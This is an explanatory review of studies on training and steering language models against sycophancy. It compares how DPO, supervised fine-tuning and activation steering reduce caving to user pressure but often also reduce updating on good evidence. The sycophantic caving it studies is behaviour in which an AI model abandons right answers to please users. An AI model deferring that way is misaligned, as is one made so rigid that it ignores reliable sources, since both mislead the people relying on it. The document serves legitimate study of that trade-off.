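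If they don't, the other speaker contributes only a candidate answer, and the rule fails wherever the model's own probabilities are wrong. A model whose training data ends before a change of government might give the former prime minister 90% and the new one 1%. It would then reject the correction however well informed the user was. A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it gives the right answer but assigns it 30% and a popular misconception 50%, it will drop the right answer as soon as someone mentions the misconception.

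The misinformation results offer slight evidence of this. One dataset, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that tend to elicit common human falsehoods from models. On TruthfulQA, balanced training raised the rate at which Mistral adopted misinformation from 31% to 55% and Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 33% to 45%, though the latter figure varied a lot between runs. The 70B model's rate fell from 38% to 28%. Half of the balanced examples reward giving in, which could also explain the increases.

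### Later training in both directions

The most similar later study separates overcorrection from the general damage that made the 70B results hard to interpret. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, once only on examples of resisting persuasion and once on examples of both resisting and accepting it. They tested the model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, and on SALAD-Bench, where the right answer is the safe one. After answering each question, the model faced three rounds of persuasion, towards a wrong answer if it had been right and towards the right one if it had been wrong. Both kinds of message opened with the same assertion, that the correct answer is actually X, usually followed by an argument or appeal.

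| Training | MMLU-Pro: cave rate | MMLU-Pro: correction rate | SALAD-Bench: cave rate | SALAD-Bench: correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the questions | 72.1% | 92.3% | 13.6% | 64.8% |
| Resist-only, all questions | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced, all questions | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Resist-only training left first-turn accuracy on MMLU-Pro almost unchanged and raised it on SALAD-Bench from 72% to 90%. The model could still answer questions but refused nearly all corrections. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, got a starker result with supervised fine-tuning. After training on resistance alone, Qwen2.5-7B kept its answer in all 125 tests with unfamiliar forms of pressure, but it updated on good evidence only 1% of the time, down from 88% before training.

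Balanced training worked well on SALAD-Bench, though its correction rate there was calculated from the roughly 50 questions that the trained model still got wrong. It achieved little on MMLU-Pro, where resist-only training with about a ninth as many examples did slightly better on both rates in Tan and colleagues' figures. Balancing the data may only have weakened the push towards resistance there. A likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B got only 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and often couldn't tell a good correction from a bad one, whereas on SALAD-Bench it could look for the safe option.

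Balancing the training examples can still remove a crude habit when the model knows the facts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the training data of Tülu 3, an open model, which includes about 250 examples of rejecting questions with a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to deny true premises, and replied that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Adding similar questions with true premises and correct answers reduced the false denials.

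When a model's own knowledge doesn't settle a question, it needs some sign of how far to trust the source. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist pressure and to update on testimony, using labels that never depended on whether the source was reliable. As they gave the updating examples more weight, the model's acceptance of a reliable source rose from 0 to 97%, while its rejection of a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0. Before this training, the model accepted the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the unreliable one 52% of the time, so the training destroyed some of its ability to tell the two apart.

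They then added the source's reliability to the training data. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives its own a probability p, and a source that is right with probability r names the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the model's answer against the source's are p(1 − r) to (1 − p)r, so the model should switch exactly when r is greater than p. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should give up an answer it considers 70% likely but keep one it considers 80% likely. After DPO on examples that covered many combinations of p and r, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct replies reached only 50%.

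The trained model's reliability threshold was about 0.1 too high. The model also relied on sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted such a claim, the model followed the audit in 25% of cases, down from 46% before training, so a dishonest source could exploit it.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model both to resist persuasion and to accept it, by penalising both mistakes. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward along similar lines, with separate terms for resisting pressure and for following the supplied context. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then answers again. It loses 0.5 points of reward if it abandons a right answer, and the same amount if it stays wrong after being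 shown the right one. The model argues against its right answers as readily as its wrong ones, so it would not benefit from changing its mind every time.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B against eleven outside models that argued with their answers. On average, the trained versions gave up right answers less often than versions trained for accuracy alone or by other standard methods, by 25 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. This comparison measured only how often the models gave up right answers. Another experiment helps show whether the models had merely got used to opposition. When the researchers removed the content of the opposing argument, along with the reward that depended on it, between half and two thirds of the improvement disappeared.

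## Preference training against pressure: lost responsiveness to evidence

When Yang and Yeung trained a model only to resist pressure, it almost stopped updating on good evidence. That is a more serious fault than rejecting a hesitant suggestion, because evidence gives the model a reason to change its answer. Ma and colleagues tested for the same problem in four open models. They used DPO to train the models to withstand pressure, to use evidence, or to do both, then compared each trained model with its original.

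### Pressure messages and reference notes

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, tested on four datasets. TruthfulQA was used here with four options per question. PopQA has open questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. EX-FEVER has claims to judge true or false, and AQuA has algebra problems with five options.

After its first answer, the model received one of three messages:

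- A pressure message names a wrong answer and gives no support for it, for example "I think the answer is Sydney. Are you sure?"
- A neutral message offers a reference note that supports the right answer.
- A third message contains the same note but presents it as the user's own claim, beginning with "I think".

The notes were Wikipedia extracts for PopQA and TruthfulQA, the dataset's explanations for EX-FEVER, and worked solutions for AQuA. Ma and colleagues measure how often a model gives up a right answer under pressure from a wrong assertion ("unsupported-yielding") and how often it corrects a wrong answer after a note ("rational-updating"). Because every note supports the right answer, the test can show that a model has stopped responding to evidence, but not whether it could tell a good note from a bad one.

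The table gives each model's rates before training, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | First-turn accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate, neutral note | Correction rate, note as user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

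On average, all four models corrected fewer answers when the note was presented as the user's claim, although its content was the same. Results differed widely between datasets. On TruthfulQA, no model corrected more than 20% of its wrong answers with either wording. On EX-FEVER, every model but Qwen3 caved more than 90% of the time, and all four corrected around 80% or more of their wrong answers after a neutral note. Since EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, some of those corrections may come more from a tendency to switch answers than from the content of the notes.

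### What the training did to Llama-3.1

Anti-pressure training taught the model to prefer replies that keep a right answer when the user pushes back. Evidence-only training taught it to prefer replies that correct a wrong answer after a note, and joint training used both sets of examples. The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1, measured on questions held out from training. Each cell lists, in order, the percentage-point changes in the cave rate, the correction rate with a neutral note, and the correction rate when the note is presented as the user's claim.

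| Dataset | Anti-pressure | Evidence-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | +20.7 / +7.8 / +7.7 | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −26.4 / +11.5 / +18.8 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | +4.2 / −12.5 / +9.1 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.7 / +15.0 / −3.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training appears to have reduced corrections more than caving, a worse result than a uniform drop in answer changes. If the held-out claims resemble those on which Ma and colleagues report baselines, the cave rate fell from about 91% to 58%, and the correction rate with a neutral explanatory note fell from about 80% to 26%. The trained model would then abandon right answers after an unsupported assertion more than twice as often as it corrected wrong ones after reading an explanation.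 First-turn accuracy also fell by 7 points, so some of the damage may be general.

The same training produced a selective change on PopQA, where the model caved far less and corrected itself more. The notes may explain part of the difference from EX-FEVER. A PopQA note often contains the answer, such as the name of the state whose capital is Magdeburg, and the model can copy it. An EX-FEVER note describes the facts, and the model has to work out from them whether the claim is true. A model that has become reluctant to reconsider its answers might still correct itself on PopQA by copying the answer from the note.

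The AQuA results suggest that the model also reacted to wording. Before training, Llama-3.1 corrected just under 80% of its wrong answers after seeing a worked solution, whether the solution was presented in a neutral note or introduced with "I think". Anti-pressure training lowered that rate by 18 points for the neutral note and by 53 points for the "I think" version. Pressure messages also begin with "I think", so the model may have learned to resist that phrase, or to resist users' claims more generally. Neither explanation accounts for the EX-FEVER results, where training weakened the effect of the neutral note slightly more than that of the user's claim.

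As a side effect, evidence-only training made the model easier to talk out of right answers on three datasets. On PopQA, however, it reduced caving by 26 points, even though the training data contained no examples of resisting pressure.

Joint training repaired the worst losses. On EX-FEVER, it kept most of the reduction in caving without lowering the correction rate. On AQuA, it restored the correction rates, but the model caved more often than before training.

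### The other models and the count of trade-offs

Ma and colleagues count the datasets, out of four, on which each type of training achieved its aim, and those on which it produced a trade-off. Each cell below gives the two counts in that order. Anti-pressure training achieved its aim if the model caved less, evidence-only training if at least one of the two correction rates rose, and joint training if it met both of these conditions.

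| Model | Anti-pressure | Evidence-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4, 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |

Anti-pressure training reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and 9 of those 12 count as trade-offs. This rule is very easy to meet, because a reduction in caving counts as a trade-off if either correction rate falls even slightly. If the training had no real effect on correction and the two rates drifted up or down independently, three quarters of the reductions would count, which is the share observed. The two rates probably move together somewhat, so the share expected by chance would be closer to half. In joint training, a trade-off means that at least one of the three rates improves and at least one worsens. Random drift would produce about 12 such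 cases in 16, and Ma and colleagues found 7.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence. Llama-3.1's 3-point loss on TruthfulQA is about two questions, because the test set has only 120 and the model initially answered nearly half correctly. EX-FEVER has 1,000 test claims, so chance can't explain a 50-point loss there. Llama-3.2 also lost 18 points of correction with the neutral note on EX-FEVER and 19 on AQuA. Gemma's largest loss, 16 points, was on PopQA and only when the note was presented as the user's claim. Large losses are therefore real but occur mainly in the two Llama models, on two of the four datasets.

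Anti-pressure training unexpectedly made Qwen3 cave more on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues point out that Qwen3 rarely caved before the training, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain why it got worse.

The training examples may be part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues drew them from each model's behaviour before training. For each model, the number of anti-pressure pairs matches, to within about three, the number of correct answers it had already kept under pressure, as calculated from its published accuracy and cave rates. Llama-3.1 had 336 of each, and Qwen3 had 1,006 pairs and about 1,003 such answers. If the pairs came from those answers, the training mostly rewarded the models for what they already did and included few or no cases where they had caved. Only about 75 of Llama-3.1's 336 pairs would have come from EX-FEVER and AQuA, so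 the model's losses on those tasks did not require much training on them.

### The same examples with supervised fine-tuning

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues repeat the experiment with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone. They say this resembles Wei and colleagues' method, but Wei's users were right half the time, and the users who apply pressure here are always wrong. Anti-pressure training reduced caving in 13 of the 16 combinations, with 9 trade-offs. Evidence-only training achieved its aim in 14, also with 9 trade-offs, and joint training produced 6 trade-offs in 16.

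The counts resemble those for DPO, but the effect on Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, which was very large under DPO, was smaller. Caving fell by 10.5 points and the correction rates by 9.5 and 9.9, while first-turn accuracy fell by 14. Llama-3.2 did worse on the same dataset. Its caving fell by 17.6 points, but its correction rate after the neutral note fell by 30.4. Qwen3 caved less on three datasets, though by no more than 6.8 points, so its failure under DPO was not inevitable with those examples. The replication supports the claim that training against pressure can make a model less responsive to evidence, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the model and the training method.

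### Looking for shared components

Ma and colleagues attribute the trade-off to shared components inside the models. Besides attention heads, a language model contains MLP neurons, which process each position in the text separately. If the same heads and neurons make a model both give in to pressure and correct itself after evidence, training that weakens one behaviour would tend to weaken the other.

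The direct way to measure a component's influence is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a conversation, copies the component's activation from one run into the other, and observes how the answer changes. Since these models have between 229,376 and 458,752 MLP neurons each, patching them one at a time would be very slow. Ma and colleagues instead used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

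1. For each question they fixed a right and a wrong answer and calculated m = log(p(right)/p(wrong)), which rises as the model comes to favour the right answer.
2. They ran the model once with no second message and once with a pressure message or a note, and recorded how much each component's activation changed.
3. They multiplied that change by the gradient of m, which says how fast m would change if the component's activation changed slightly. The estimated effect of component v is the average over questions of (v with message − v without message) × ∂m/∂v.
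4. They ranked the components by the absolute size of this estimate, once for pressure on questions the model had answered correctly and once for notes on questions it had answered wrongly, and compared the tops of the two rankings.

Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.2 to 0.7 under pressure, and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect on m is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, which lowers the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 18%.

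On TruthfulQA, the two lists of the top 50 neurons shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, and the two lists of the top 50 attention heads shared 26 to 35 heads. Across all four datasets, the overlap was 38 to 90% for the top 50 neurons and 26 to 80% for the top 5,000. Two random selections would overlap by less than 0.03% for 50 neurons and about 1 to 2% for 5,000.

The estimates are rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), whose method Ma and colleagues follow, reports only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and actual effects for connections between components. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which the method overlooks important components, one of which is that positive and negative effects cancel out. Ma and colleagues therefore checked their lists with real patching on PopQA, copying the activations of the top 5,000 components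 from a run with pressure, or with a note, into a run without a second message. This reproduced 63 to 85% of the message's effect on m, while random sets of the same size reproduced almost none.

So the listed components account for much of each message's effect. But Ma and colleagues tested the pressure list only with pressure and the evidence list only with evidence. To show that the two behaviours depend on the same components, they would have needed to change one behaviour using the other's list.

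Overlap alone is a poor substitute, because unrelated tasks also share components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that two tasks in the older model GPT-2 Medium, picking the right person's name and naming an object's colour, share about 78% of their attention heads. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an overlap of at least 0.25 for every pair of tasks, where overlap is the number of components the two tasks share divided by the total number of distinct components across both. By that measure, the top 50 neurons on TruthfulQA overlap by 0.47 to 0.82, but neurons are much smaller units than attention heads, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

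Some of the overlap probably comes from neurons that help to produce any answer. A neuron that raises the probability of option B would rank high on both lists if pressure and a note each pushed the model towards B. Ranking by absolute size also puts a neuron on both lists if it favours the wrong answer under pressure and the right one after a note. The comparison lacks a control list made with a harmless follow-up such as "Please repeat your final answer."

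Shapira and colleagues used controls of this kind for individual weights, the numbers that training adjusts. About a third of the weights they selected for sycophancy were also selected for updating on reliable sources. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70 to 85% of the original weights, while far fewer were also selected for a factual retrieval task. When they removed the sycophancy weights, the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, which is causal evidence that Ma and colleagues' patching doesn't provide.

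### What a cosine of 0.6 means

As further evidence, Ma and colleagues compared the directions in which pressure and notes shift a model's internal state. At each layer, this state is a vector, or long list of numbers. They averaged the change in the vector caused by pressure, did the same for notes, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Averaged over layers, the similarity was between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset, and typically about 0.6. Ma and colleagues conclude that steering a model along one direction would tend to change both behaviours, and their steering tests had only modest success in separating the two.

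Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between similar directions but withdrew the result as evidence, because shuffling the labels that marked which answers the model had kept or changed still gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. Lee attributes this to strong correlations among the numbers in a model's internal state. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, the difference between any two groups will tend to lie along them too. If all of it lay along a single direction, every cosine would be 1 or −1.

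In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured a related effect in Qwen3-14B. They built a direction from the differences within 128 pairs of anti-sycophancy examples, then rebuilt it 320 times, reversing each pair with a probability of one half. The reversals should cancel what the pairs have in common, yet about a quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Fully random directions had cosines very close to zero. When the differences lie largely along one line, adding them with random signs gives a shorter vector that often still lies near that line. More pairs don't automatically help, because the vector's components along the line and away from it shrink at the same rate.

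It is unclear how far this undermines Ma and colleagues' figure, because the two papers define their directions differently. Lee derives the steering direction by comparing the model's states for right answers it kept with those for right answers it abandoned, all after the same challenge. Shuffling the "kept" and "abandoned" labels is a natural test of whether that direction has anything to do with caving. Ma and colleagues compare states with and without a second message, using all the questions in each group, including those on which the model didn't change its answer, so they have no such labels to shuffle.

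Chance alignment is also a poor explanation of Ma and colleagues' result. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the rebuilt directions pointed backwards about as often as forwards, and Lee saw the sign of the raw cosine flip between two runs that differed only in their labels. All 16 of Ma and colleagues' averages, by contrast, are positive. These averages are not independent, but noise alone would probably have made some of them negative.

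The general similarity of activations also doesn't explain why Ma and colleagues found cosines near 1 in some of Gemma's middle layers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3 even unrelated neutral sentences have a cosine of almost 0.99. But Ma and colleagues subtract one state from another, which cancels any constant component present in both, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out for directions of this type.

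A more likely source of inflation is the second message itself. Both of Ma and colleagues' directions compare a longer conversation with a shorter one, so both include whatever changes when a user replies at all. Suppose any reply shifts the model's state by a vector s, pressure adds a vector p, and a note adds a vector e. Let all three be perpendicular, with p and e of equal length, so that pressure and evidence have nothing specific in common. The cosine between s + p and s + e is then

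|s|² / (|s|² + |p|²)

which equals 0.6 when s is only about 1.2 times as long as p. An ordinary reaction to being answered could therefore produce the typical value on its own.

Nobody has measured the length of s in these models. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) gives some idea of the effect a shared factor can have. In a speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using recordings of the same speakers for both. Ma and colleagues could check their own figure by subtracting the effect of a harmless follow-up before comparing the directions. Lee instead trained a classifier to recognise which wrong answers a model would correct, then tested whether it could predict which right answers the model would abandon. Chance performance on such a test is 50% however the model's states are arranged. Lee's result depended on how much the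 model could write before its final answer.

Lee's objection thus applies here too, because without a baseline for comparison, a cosine of 0.6 can't show that caving and correcting share a mechanism. Without that baseline, the case for a shared mechanism depends on the component overlap and on Shapira and colleagues' removal of weights.

Ma and colleagues also argue that training is more selective where the two behaviours share less, but their results only partly support this. In the two Llama models, the two behaviours' top 5,000 neurons overlapped by 64 to 71% on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where anti-pressure training reduced corrections the most, and by 38 to 44% on the other two datasets. The pattern reverses across models. Gemma had the highest overlap on every dataset and the best record in joint training, while Qwen3 had the lowest overlap on three datasets and the most trade-offs, though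 it also had the least caving to remove. Training could also be selective when the overlap was large. On EX-FEVER, 71% of Llama-3.1's top neurons were shared, yet joint training reduced caving by 26 points without lowering either correction rate.

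## Steering against agreement: less assent to true statements

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. It is therefore a cleaner test of contrarianism than fine-tuning or DPO, which can also damage what the model knows. Researchers can vary the strength of the steering and compare the same model with and without it.

To build a steering vector against agreement, a researcher collects cases in which the model agreed with a user and cases in which it disagreed, and records its internal state at one layer just before each reply. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

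v = mean(disagree) − mean(agree)

While the model writes new replies, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the state h at the same layer:

h(new) = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, with averages of (1, 2) for disagreement and (3, 1) for agreement. Then v is (−2, 1), and steering with α = 2 adds (−4, 2) to every state. Nothing in this calculation separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong.

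### Asking about both sides of a topic

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a vector of this kind on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 25 topics with two contradictory statements each. Thirteen topics are matters of opinion, six are common misconceptions, and six are well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth. Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation, presented one of the statements as the user's opinion, and asked for a YES or NO with an explanation. Buchan collected 20 answers to each statement.

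Without steering, the model always agreed that cats are better pets than dogs, and it agreed 95% of the time that dogs are better than cats. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books. Testing only the first statement would have made this stable preference look like sycophancy. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, mostly questions of taste.

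Less agreement on these topics could come about in three ways:

- The vector reduces only deference to the user, so agreement with true statements stays the same.
- The vector makes the model disagree with everything, and both kinds of agreement fall equally.
- The vector weakens agreement in general, but some agreement gives way more easily.

With α = 2, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%, while agreement with true factual statements fell by 14.3% from 95.7%. Buchan concludes that the vector weakens agreement in general and that sycophantic agreement is easier to weaken. In a check on some of the statements, a random vector produced a gap of 7.3 points between the two drops, compared with 74.6 for the real vector.

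Buchan also reports a 20% fall for true statements, which covers all six facts. The 14.3% figure seems to leave one out. The six baselines average about 89%, and the average reaches 95.7% only without the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model affirmed 55% of the time. Leaving it out makes the baselines easier to compare but hides the largest drop. Agreement with that statement must have fallen by roughly half or more for the two figures to be consistent.

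A test made up only of false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with true ones, such as that the Earth is round. Even before steering, the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat or that the moon landing was faked, so those rates could hardly fall further, and they stayed near zero after steering.

### How firmly the model agreed

The model may have affirmed one kind of statement more firmly than the other before steering, even if the measured agreement rates were similar. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of YES by 5 for every statement. A statement the model affirms 95% of the time would drop to about 11%, but one it affirms 99.9% of the time would drop only to 87%. Twenty answers can't reliably distinguish these two starting rates, so the same shift in log-odds could produce very different drops in agreement. Comparing the model's probabilities of YES before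 and after steering would show how much of the difference comes from the starting probabilities.

Buchan's other results fit the idea that steering removes weakly held agreement first. For each topic, the lower of the two agreement rates predicted how much steering would change the answers (a correlation of 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics). Buchan notes that this measure may reflect shallow agreement rather than sycophancy. One topic, the ethics of zoos, did not fit the pattern. The model's agreement rates were 73% for the claim that zoos are unethical and 87% for the claim that they are ethical, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with the 72% predicted from the other topics.

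The prompt also affected the results. Buchan repeated part of the test using the same vector at half the strength, with a neutral prompt and with one that cast the model as an expert giving an honest assessment. Each cell shows agreement before and after steering.

| Prompt | Three sycophantic topics | Three true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
| Neutral | 5.0% → 0% | 100% → 70.0% |
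| Expert | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

With the neutral prompt, the model showed almost no sycophancy, yet steering reduced its agreements with true statements from 30 to about 21. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test used only three statements. Still, a developer who kept such a vector on all the time would risk doing the most harm in ordinary conversations, where the model had little sycophancy to remove.

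Buchan's test forces a YES or NO, so it also can't rule out that the vector partly encodes a tendency to write the word "NO". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a control for tests in which the model chooses between options A and B. It reverses the order of the options and measures separately how far steering moves the model towards a letter and towards the content of an answer. The equivalent for Buchan's test would be to ask "Am I wrong?", so that agreeing with the user requires a NO.

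### Two kinds of agreement, one vector

Buchan then looked for a difference between sycophantic and factual agreement inside the model. For each kind, Buchan took the subspace spanned by the ten directions along which the model's states varied most. The overlap between the two subspaces was 0.153, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Random divisions of the same states gave an average overlap of 0.317, so the two kinds of agreement were more distinct than chance would produce. But the steering vector lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one. Steering could therefore disturb both kinds of agreement, even though the model represented them differently.

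Subject matter may explain some of that distinctness. The sycophantic states came mostly from questions about pets, drinks and seasons, and the factual ones from statements about science and history. Random divisions mix these subjects, so sorting the states by subject alone might also produce a low score. A fairer control would divide the topics at random and keep all the states from one topic together.

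Since the vector lay equally in both subspaces, the geometry doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan suggests that the two kinds of agreement may respond differently as the model generates its reply word by word. Alternatively, individual attention heads may carry a distinction that blurs when their outputs are added. In that case, steering the heads separately should work better.

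Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, offer the best evidence that a vector can separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. They built a vector for each behaviour by contrasting it with all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). Buchan steered at layer 8, which may be too early to separate the two, although steering Llama-3 at layer 24 had almost no effect.

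In three models, adding the vector for false agreement raised that behaviour by 7 to 17 points on average and changed the other behaviours by at most 1.5. But Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer, so before steering the models almost never endorsed a false claim and almost always endorsed a true one. Steering could add sycophantic agreement or remove genuine agreement, but there was almost no sycophantic agreement to remove. The experiment therefore could not test whether genuine agreement survives when steering removes the sycophantic kind, which developers need to know.

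A harder test used questions from SycophancyEval, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. The vector for false agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other. But agreement with true claims was only 6.2% before steering, so it could not fall much.

These vectors need examples sorted by whether the user is right, much like the reward penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, and more elaborate steering doesn't remove that need. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) split the model's state into the part that varies most between sycophantic and honest examples and the remainder, then multiply the first by β² and the second by β. Raising β reduced sycophancy fairly steadily in three models, by up to 15.4 points on average. Chen, Feng and colleagues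 warn that too high a value could make a model reject valid opinions, but their scoring method can't show whether this happens. They count a reply as honest if it gives the answer the model chose without a user's opinion, and as sycophantic if it gives the different answer the user suggested, so a model that ignored every user's opinion would score very well.

### Steering after pushback

Steering can suppress the correction of wrong answers as well as agreement with statements. Lee steered models after a user had expressed bare doubt about a multiple-choice answer, using a vector that points from abandoned right answers towards kept ones. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, strong steering lowered the cave rate from 6.1% to 0 and the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same because the lost corrections offset the right answers kept.

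This is almost purely a blanket change, and other ways of calculating the vector in that model produced the same trade-off. Results were less clear in two larger models. In Qwen3-8B the vector lowered caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and in OLMo-2 7B it had no more effect than a random vector. In both Qwen models, Lee read the second answer without letting the model reason first.

Lee also tried to steer only where it would help, applying the vector only when a classifier judged that the model's first answer was probably right. Some versions also steered the other way when the answer was probably wrong. These methods raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. When Lee replaced the classifier's guesses with the answer key, the gains were 6.9 and 1.5 points. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rank the right one higher about 81% of the time,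 which was too unreliable to capture much of the benefit.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate their vectors for pressure and for reference notes, which pointed in similar directions. They removed from each the part that lay along the other, which makes the result perpendicular to the other original vector:

v(pressure, new) = v(pressure) − projection of v(pressure) onto v(note)

They tested both versions on TruthfulQA in four models. In each model, they steered whole layers, attention heads or MLP neurons to reduce caving, increase correction or do both, for a total of 36 settings per version. They call a setting selective if it doesn't increase caving and it raises the correction rate both for a neutral note and for the same note presented as the user's claim. The original vectors were selective in 5 settings and the separated ones in 10.

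The improvement is fragile because the test has only 120 questions. In seven of the ten settings, at least one of the two correction rates rose by a single question. If a setting had to gain at least two corrections on each rate to qualify, the number of qualifying settings would rise only from 2 with the original vectors to 3 with the separated ones. The three separated settings that meet this stricter rule all steer Gemma-3-4B's attention heads. Steering those heads with the original vectors produced the largest selective effect, cutting caving by 10.3 points and raising the two correction rates by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

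Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues also had their best results with attention heads in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). They trained a small classifier on each head to recognise when the model was caving to bare doubt, then used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors in the most informative heads. They report cave rates and accuracy but not correction rates, which can be calculated from the other two with Lee's formula for how pushback changes accuracy. The steered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.3% after pushback, with a cave rate of 25.0%, so its correction rate was about 22%. The table lists these calculated rates beside Lee's measured ones. All three rows are for bare doubt.

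| Steering | Cave rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one layer (Lee) | 6.1% → 0% | 13.8% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, attention heads (Genadi and colleagues) | 51.7% → 25.0% | about 25% → 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B, attention heads (Genadi and colleagues) | 40.7% → 34.4% | about 24% → 39% |

By this calculation, steering the heads halved Llama's caving while only slightly reducing its correction rate, and it improved both rates in Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions, so Llama's drop in correction amounts to roughly two answers. Some of Llama's reduction in caving wasn't specific to the learned vector, since random vectors in the same heads also lowered caving, to 42.7%. On two other question sets, the learned vectors lowered caving by 5 to 7 points in Llama, far less than the 27 points in the table, and by 1 to 8 points in Gemma.

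Of the steering methods published in 2026, this one comes closest to passing a two-sided test, but only in two small models and only when the user expresses doubt without giving a reason, as in "Are you sure?" A vector that helps a model keep its answer in that case could still make it deny that the Earth is round. Running Buchan's paired statements with these vectors would check for that and also test the suggestion that the distinction is clearer in individual attention heads than in a whole layer.

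## Less deferential frontier models that also ignore good sources

Most of the models discussed so far were small, open models that researchers had altered. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in four unaltered commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 deferred to users much less than Sonnet 5 did, but it also followed experts, textbooks and tools much less.

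### The same claim from different speakers

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, and at first the researchers used only those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence in favour of a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong one that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored highest. The sentence either accompanied the question or came after the model's answer, following the words "Are you sure?" The model had to reply with only an option letter.

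The researchers kept the question and the wrong option fixed and changed the speaker:

- The user says, "I believe the answer is C."
- A third party with no credentials says so, as in "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C."
- A credible source says so, such as a professor who teaches the subject, a standard textbook, or several independent sources that agree.
- The model calls a lookup tool, and the tool returns C.

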